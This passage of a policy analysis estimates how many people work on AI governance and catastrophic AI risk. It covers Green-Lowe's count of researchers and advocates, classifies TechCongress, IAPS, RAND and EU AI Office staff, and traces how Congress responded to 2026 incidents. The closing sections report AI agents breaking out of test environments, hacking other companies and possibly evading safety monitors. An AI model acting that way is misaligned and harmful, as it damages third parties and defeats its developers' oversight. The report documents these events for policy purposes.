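The same nonprofit had estimated about 400 people in late 2022, with a range of 200 to 1,000. About a quarter of them, or roughly 100, worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. McAleese's figure for that year was also 100, but the two figures are not fully independent, because one of the three methods behind the estimate used his list.

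Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that the group had commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record). From his own knowledge of the organizations, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, worked on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue unintended aims. His figure includes technical researchers, who may well be the majority.

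A newer count, published in March 2026, covers safety staff at AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), four companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

Few of these people belong in a count of policy staff. McAleese put OpenAI at 15 FTEs in technical safety and ten in governance, an eighth of the figure Olson gave about six months later. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff in between, but most of the difference probably comes from whom each counted as working on safety. Estimates of policy staff could easily differ as much for the same reason.

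### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe, writing as Mass Driver (2025), published his count in *We're not advertising enough* on May 22, 2025. He counted only people working on American AI governance, and he wanted to know how many did research and how many tried to persuade officials.

He searched organizations' websites and LinkedIn, and left out anyone whose public biography didn't mention AI governance. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications and similar roles as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to the work they supported, and counted some people as half-time because they also worked on other subjects. His totals were 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

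Green-Lowe left out several groups:

- government employees, because they aren't supposed to advocate particular policies;
- technical safety researchers, most professors and full-time students;
- people who recruit for the field, raise money for it or organize its conferences;
- people who want to leave all decisions about AI to individual companies;
- Epoch AI's 22 staff, whose forecasts he did not consider mainly governance research;
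- the ten people at his own organization, which he expected to close.

The last exclusion raised the ratio of researchers to advocates, which would have been about three to one if all ten had counted as advocates. Leaving out Epoch AI lowered it. Green-Lowe also thought that counting British researchers whose work was useful in Washington, including 32 FTEs in research posts at GovAI, would have raised the ratio.

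Adding Green-Lowe's 258 FTEs to McAleese's 489 would count many people twice, but the two counts can help check each other. Even on a generous reading, McAleese's table has only about 200 FTEs at non-government organizations that are wholly or partly American, including Epoch AI. Green-Lowe found more people without counting Epoch AI, which suggests that McAleese missed several dozen people in the United States. However, Green-Lowe's definition was also wider, because he included people who supported some kind of active AI governance even if they wouldn't have said they worked on AI safety.

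Outsiders can't check Green-Lowe's count in detail, because he did not publish the names. He thought a public list would distract from his argument and upset organizations that preferred a low profile, but he offered to show the list privately to people with a good reason to see it. McAleese's table has mistakes, but readers could find them and he could respond.

### Whether advocates should outnumber researchers

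Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards. He argued that AI companies have strong incentives to release dangerous systems too early, and that only political action can change those incentives. In his view, research helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is worth having on a crew of 1,000, but a crew of two would build more houses if both people built.

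He then ranked types of work by their distance from a change in companies' incentives:

| Steps removed | Type of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials pass and enforce rules |
| 1 | Advocates persuade officials |
| 2 | Policy staff draft bills or run polls that advocates can use |
| 3 | Researchers suggest policies or comment on other people's proposals |
| 4 | Researchers classify risks, make forecasts or discuss general principles |

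Green-Lowe wanted most of the field to work on persuading officials and perhaps 10 or 20 percent to draft policies. Most of the research he had seen was three or four steps removed from changing policy. He argued that even an excellent paper on extinction risk changes nothing unless someone turns it into a proposal, someone else takes the proposal to Congress, and Congress acts.

He had some evidence from his own meetings that a conversation could help congressional staff where new research would not. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data center was.

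Green-Lowe had an interest in this conclusion, since his advocacy group needed money and he was asking donors to move funds from research to advocacy. That doesn't make him wrong, but his argument has several weaknesses.

Green-Lowe's count excludes government staff, yet congressional aides, agency officials and the EU AI Office can all read research without an advocate to bring it to them, and hundreds of officials can use the same paper. Researchers can also sometimes work on rules directly, as Markus Anderljung did with the EU's code of practice.

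Counting by job title also misses advocacy by researchers, such as the licensing proposal Jeff Alstott sent to congressional aides and the briefings IAPS writes for officials. Green-Lowe anticipated this objection and calculated that if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates, there would effectively be about 180 researchers and 65 advocates. He thought part-timers would be less effective because they get less practice and know fewer people in Congress.

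But the one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers spent a third of their time briefing officials and did it as well as full-time advocates, there would be the equivalent of 135 researchers and 123 advocates. A survey of how researchers spend their time would settle much of this disagreement.

Green-Lowe's own reasoning doesn't always favor a majority of advocates. Elsewhere in the series of posts, he suggested that the value of the field's work was roughly the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy. If each is proportional to the number of people working on it, the best split of 258 people is 129 researchers and 129 advocates. Advocates should outnumber researchers only if extra research brings smaller gains than extra advocacy. For example, if the quality of ideas grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the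 best split would be about 86 researchers and 172 advocates.

Green-Lowe thought research had become less valuable because the field had already established that some regulation was needed. He considered simple measures, such as outside audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, clearly better than nothing. People who are less sure which policies would help have more reason to fund research. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus in 2021 about how to respond to advanced AI, and in 2023 he still supported particular policies only tentatively. A donor with such doubts might also worry that a clumsy campaign would make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that is hard to repeal.

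Moving researchers into advocacy would have drawbacks too. Green-Lowe wrote that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that few people who choose research are like this. He believed many could learn, but some would probably give up work they do well for work they do badly. Hiring former congressional aides would avoid this problem, though they would need time to learn about AI.

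His argument is most convincing for research that already contains a usable proposal. He said that many such ideas had sat online for years without anyone taking them to Congress. Someone could test this by checking how many of 50 policy proposals from 2022 and 2023 reached a congressional office and how many became draft bills. If most went no further than publication, another advocate would probably be worth more than another researcher.

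## What share of the new workforce works on catastrophic risk

Published job descriptions suggest that only a minority of the new AI policy staff clearly work on catastrophic risk. None of the 15 technologists TechCongress placed in Congress in 2026 has a portfolio that mentions AI-enabled weapons or loss of control over AI. The safety unit makes up a little over a quarter of the EU AI Office's staff. The estimated share can be several times higher or lower depending on which subjects one counts as catastrophic risk and how one treats vague job descriptions.

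### Three rules for what counts

The estimates below use three rules, each of which includes everything in the one before it:

- **Strict:** loss of human control over advanced AI.
- **Middle:** also AI-enabled biological and chemical attacks, and large cyberattacks.
- **Broad:** also export controls on advanced chips, and the security of AI models against theft or tampering.

The middle rule is closest to the usual meaning of catastrophic AI risk, which includes mass death through misuse. The strict rule would leave out an analyst who spends all year on AI-designed viruses. The broad rule includes many people with other motives, such as competition with China or a company's profits.

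For each rule, the low figure includes only people whose published work names a subject the rule covers. The high figure also includes people with a general subject, such as "AI governance" or "cybersecurity", that could include a subject the rule covers.

### Mission, portfolio and hours

Suppose an analyst works for a think tank that wants to prevent AI catastrophes. She spends 20 percent of her time on loss of control, 30 percent on chip exports and the rest on automation and jobs. She counts as one person working on catastrophic risk under all three rules if she is classified by her employer's mission or by her portfolio. If she is counted by hours, she is 0.2 full-time equivalents under the strict and middle rules and 0.5 under the broad one.

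McAleese counted about 500 people, relying mainly on employers' missions and guessing the relevant share of staff. Missions can be a poor guide to what fellows in particular work on. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a page on an effective altruism website, lists the program under "Global catastrophic risks", but the fellows' host offices assign their work. Julia Pan, whom Open Philanthropy called an AI fellow in an early class, went to the Senate's subcommittee on space and science.

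A person's background can also be a misleading guide to what they work on. Katherine Jin co-founded a biotechnology company that makes products to protect health workers from infection, according to TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Her work in Congress covers data centers, AI regulation, automation and privacy rather than biosecurity.

Portfolios are therefore better evidence of who works on catastrophic risk than missions or biographies, but they don't show how much time AI policy staff spend on it. No public source seems to record that.

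### The 15 TechCongress fellows of 2026

In April 2026, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* listed each fellow's portfolio. In the table, "named" means the portfolio mentions a subject the rule covers, and "possible" means it mentions AI, cybersecurity or chips too generally to tell whether the rule applies.

| Fellow and host office | Published portfolio, shortened | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
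| Alexander Koch, House Foreign Affairs Committee | Export controls, semiconductors | No | No | Named |
| Daniel Reichert, Sen. Wyden | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection | No | Possible | Possible |
| Elizabeth Merrigan, Sen. Schatz | AI governance, online safety, privacy, Senate modernization | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Evan Straka, Sen. Warner | AI and work, government performance, AI tools for staff | No | No | No |
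| Hope Mango, House China committee | AI, semiconductors, quantum, robotics | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Indri Adisoemarta, Rep. Matsui | Energy, environment, technology | No | No | No |
| Jeremy Yu, Rep. Fedorchak | AI and energy, including data centers | No | No | No |
| Katherine Jin, Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | AI regulation and ethics, data centers, automation, privacy | Possible | Possible | Possible |
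| Kent Keil, Sen. Rounds | AI, data, quantum, workforce | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| La Chiara Landrum, House Appropriations Committee | Committee modernization | No | No | No |
| Matthew McMillan, Rep. Trahan | Consumer protection, mainly privacy | No | No | No |
| Nate Owens, Sen. Schmitt | AI and emerging technology for national security | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rae Moar, House Oversight Committee | Federal technology, including AI, privacy and cybersecurity | Possible | Possible | Possible |
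| Stephen Duraiswamy, Rep. Van Epps | Science, space, cybersecurity, energy, finance, education | No | Possible | Possible |
| Yalini Prabhakaran, House Judiciary Committee | AI, intellectual property, antitrust, surveillance | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The share working on catastrophic risk is 0 to 47 percent (zero to seven of 15) under the strict rule, 0 to 60 percent under the middle rule, and 7 to 67 percent under the broad rule.

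The low figures are probably nearer the truth. Someone hired to work on loss of control would want it listed in the portfolio, and most of the seven possible cases list several other subjects. If each of the seven spent a tenth of the year on loss of control, that would total 0.7 full-time equivalents, or about 5 percent of the class. Mixed portfolios aren't new either. In 2025, Lauren Luo covered AI, privacy, antitrust and consumer protection for Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

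A few cases could reasonably be classified differently. Mango works on semiconductors for a committee on competition with China, so she very likely deals with export controls. Counting her as named would double the low figure under the broad rule, from one fellow to two. Adisoemarta's "technology policy" might include almost anything, and counting it as possible would raise each of the high figures by seven percentage points.

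McMillan's entry lists privacy, but his host, Representative Lori Trahan, co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, and a small office might well ask its technologist to read the draft's part on frontier AI. The class's sixteenth member, Chris Pisani, specializes in oversight of AI, cyber and space, but the denominator excludes him because TechCongress lists no host office for him.

### Projects at think tanks

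A think tank fellow usually has one or two projects, which are easier to classify than a congressional portfolio. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) says that fellows in its program choose their own research projects, so GovAI's mission can't settle how many of its first Washington fellows studied catastrophic risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offers a clearer sample from the same year. IAPS lists 27 fellows for 2025, and 19 of the profiles describe work done during the fellowship:

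| Classification | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | A US–China system for reporting AI incidents such as loss of control; changes to an AI risk evaluation bill and a briefing on models that notice when they are being tested |
| Added by the middle rule | 2 | A report on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks largely on their own |
| Added by the broad rule | 4 | Export controls on memory chips; ways to verify chip export controls; protecting models from tampering; security at AI companies |
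| Possible | 4 | International "red lines" for AI; preventing serious AI incidents; scenario planning; a map of the AI supply chain |
| Outside all three | 7 | Military AI, European AI strategy, national AI "sovereignty", authoritarianism, Russia, technology competition, public finances |

The low figures are therefore two fellows (11 percent) under the strict rule, four (21 percent) under the middle rule and eight (42 percent) under the broad rule.

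The report on hacking agents is the hardest to classify. Aditya Singh, one of the two fellows who worked on it, studied how such agents might try to get money and computing power. An agent that does this under a criminal group's direction is being misused, while one that does it against its developers' wishes is out of control. Counting both fellows under the strict rule would double its low figure to 21 percent. Also adding three of the possible cases gives the strict rule's high figure of seven of 19, or 37 percent. The supply chain map could count only under the broad rule, whose high figure is 12 of 19, or 63 percent.

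Eight profiles include no fellowship project. Matt Smith, for example, works on AI and biosecurity at Johns Hopkins, which would count under the middle rule, but it's unclear from his profile whether he did this work as an IAPS fellow. Several fellows worked on British or European policy, so the sample isn't limited to Washington.

The next class is harder to categorize because IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes its 28 people mostly by their careers and interests. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum studies when AI systems with different goals would seek the same means, such as resources, which falls well within the strict rule. Keaton Lee studies tests of AI's biological knowledge. But others include a Marine Corps pilot and a German local politician, and any fellow could take up a new subject during the fellowship.

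RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology doesn't publish how many people work on each subject, so its work can be classified only by subject. None of the eight research areas RAND lists is specifically about loss of control, but technology policy and governance could include it, so the strict count is zero or one of the eight areas.

Two areas fit the middle rule. AI in biology aims to prevent misuse, and AI security partly concerns what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Biological resilience is ambiguous because better detection of new pathogens would help against both AI-enabled attacks and natural pandemics. Including it and technology policy gives the high figure of four of eight areas. The broad rule could also add the area on computing power, which studies compute as a tool of AI policy. Mirror biology is outside all three rules because it could cause a catastrophe with or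 without AI.

A list of research areas can miss relevant work. The article that RAND researchers published in 2025 describes six routes to war, one of which is an accident in which a military AI escapes control. Such a list would not show that route because the article is mainly about something else.

Counting staff instead of subjects gives a partial check. The 15 to 30 people planned for the AI security portfolio would alone be 20 to 40 percent of the center's staff under the broad rule. The biology researchers would raise the share by an unknown amount.

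### The AI Office's safety unit

The AI Office is the only large employer covered here with a published headcount for a unit that works on catastrophic risk. According to counts from 2026, its safety unit has 36 to 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff, or 26 to 29 percent.

This share is calculated by unit, so it includes people who are not risk specialists. For example, the European Commission (2025) has advertised for an administrative agent to manage the head of unit's calendar, file enforcement documents and help plan work trips. A count of people who support work on catastrophic risk can include this agent, but a count of specialists should not.

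The call for enforcement staff in 2027 describes ten kinds of technology specialist. Only one description mentions loss of control, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks to fundamental rights. Another lists experience in AI alignment as a qualification. The European Commission did not say how many of each kind it would hire.

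A tender for outside help gives a better idea of the unit's priorities. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025) split the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The sixth pays for software to test AI agents, for use across the different risks.

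One of the five risk contracts, on loss of control, fits the strict rule, and three fit the middle rule. If the unit's staff divided their time equally among the five risks, the equivalent of seven or eight people (5 to 6 percent of the whole Office) would work on loss of control, and 22 to 24 (15 to 17 percent) on the three risks that fit the middle rule. The equal split is an assumption. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million but did not divide the sum by risk, and staff may spend their time quite differently from contractors.

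A count of AI Office staff can also be too low because it leaves out contractors who work on catastrophic risk. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that FAR.AI, a safety research organization, would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its consortium will supply the AI Office with attack scenarios, tests for them and assessments of advanced models.

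The compliance unit is the other ambiguous case, because it helps enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Counting all the staff it had at the end of July 2026 would raise the share to 72 of 145, or 50 percent. That is surely too high, since the unit also runs a help desk for businesses and a voluntary scheme called the AI Pact, according to a vacancy notice (European Commission, 2025). Counting half of its staff would give 38 percent.

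The four units that mostly promote AI belong only in the denominator.

### Shares for each group

| Group | Denominator | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress fellows, April 2026 | 15 fellows | 0–47% | 0–60% | 7–67% |
| IAPS fellows, 2025 | 19 fellows with a described project | 11–37% | 21–37% | 42–63% |
| RAND's AI and security center | 8 research areas, not staff | 0–13% | 25–50% | 25–63% |
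| AI Office, counting the whole safety unit | About 140 staff | 26–29% | 26–29% | 26–29% |
| AI Office, dividing the unit's time equally among the tender's five risks | About 140 staff | 5–6% | 15–17% | 15–17% |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless, because some are shares of people and others are shares of subjects. They also do not represent the whole workforce. IAPS, for example, chose its fellows for a program about advanced AI, so a privacy think tank's figures would presumably be much lower.

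It is unclear how many of Horizon's fellows work on catastrophic risk, because their fields, mainly AI and biotechnology, are too broad to classify. This is a serious gap, since they probably outnumber TechCongress's fellows by about three to one. Horizon could fill it by publishing a list of its fellows' portfolios, as TechCongress does.

The share of ordinary congressional aides who work on catastrophic risk cannot be estimated, because there is no count of how many aides cover AI. One person in 24 on Stanford's course mentioned AI alignment and control, but that is no basis for an estimate. The share also cannot be estimated for state legislatures, most federal agencies or the world, because the same data is missing.

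### Whether priorities changed in 2026

Portfolios from April may be a poor guide to an aide's work in September, because aides work on what their members ask for and members respond to the news. The security incidents of summer 2026 were a good test of how quickly an aide's work can change. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

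Congress reacted within days. On July 23, the day ABC News published *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the Washington Examiner reported a new House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic on August 10 (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). They asked how the companies monitored their agents during tests and called for hearings.

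Representative Doris Matsui co-led the letter to OpenAI. Her TechCongress fellow was Indri Adisoemarta, who counts as a "no" under all three rules because of her April portfolio. Adisoemarta may have helped with the letter, although nothing published shows that she did. If she did, her classification was out of date within four months.

By September the subject had spread well beyond the usual specialists. Anthropic insiders had warned that AI could end humanity. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Members still disagreed about whether to act at all, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

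On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". The subcommittee normally handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so staff who had not expected to spend the year on AI probably worked on the hearing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that AI companies were trying to automate their own research and that he saw about a 50 percent chance they would succeed by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He warned that people would then depend on AI systems' own explanations of what was happening, a warning that clearly falls under the strict rule.

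Much of the Senate hearing on AI agents needed more ordinary expertise. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman, asked why AI developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage they cause, and a Georgetown law professor discussed which existing laws might apply (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An aide who knows liability law could prepare questions on these topics without having studied AI alignment.

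Think tanks outside the AI safety field also turned to the subject, and a count of safety organizations would miss them. The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, which is best known for its work on elections, courts and government power, published advice by Amos Toh on investigating the incidents (Toh (2026), *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*). Later in the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called for a special committee of both chambers to deal with the dangers of automated AI research.

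This supports the objection that general AI staff can move to catastrophic risk work in a crisis. A large reserve of people who understand Congress, investigations and technology law is worth having, and the high figures for TechCongress are best read as a rough measure of that reserve.

But the shift in attention may have involved little work. If three aides each spent two weeks preparing the September hearing, it took about an eighth of one person's working year. Some of the work also requires a specialist. After Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, the lawmakers asked OpenAI whether its models had evaded its safety controls. Almost any aide can write that question, but judging the company's answer takes someone who knows how such monitoring works and what a misleading account would leave out.

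Redirecting staff to catastrophic risk also takes time away from other subjects. An aide who switches from privacy to rogue AI agents for a month can switch back just as quickly when the news changes.

There is much less evidence that the incidents changed hiring. Representative Nathaniel Moran's plan to recruit an aide for AI became public in October, but this is only one post, and he may have had other reasons. Horizon must have planned its rapid response program before the July incidents, because applications closed on July 22. The AI Office's 40 posts were part of its preparations to enforce the AI Act. European concern about advanced models also began before the summer. Pisonero Hernández reported that the parliamentary question about the Office's technical staff followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model.

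TechCongress does not seem to have updated its fellows' portfolios since April, so the next evidence from Congress will probably be the placements of its 2027 class. Because TechCongress is recruiting that class mainly for subjects other than AI, a low number of fellows working on catastrophic risk could reflect its recruiting priorities rather than demand from congressional offices.
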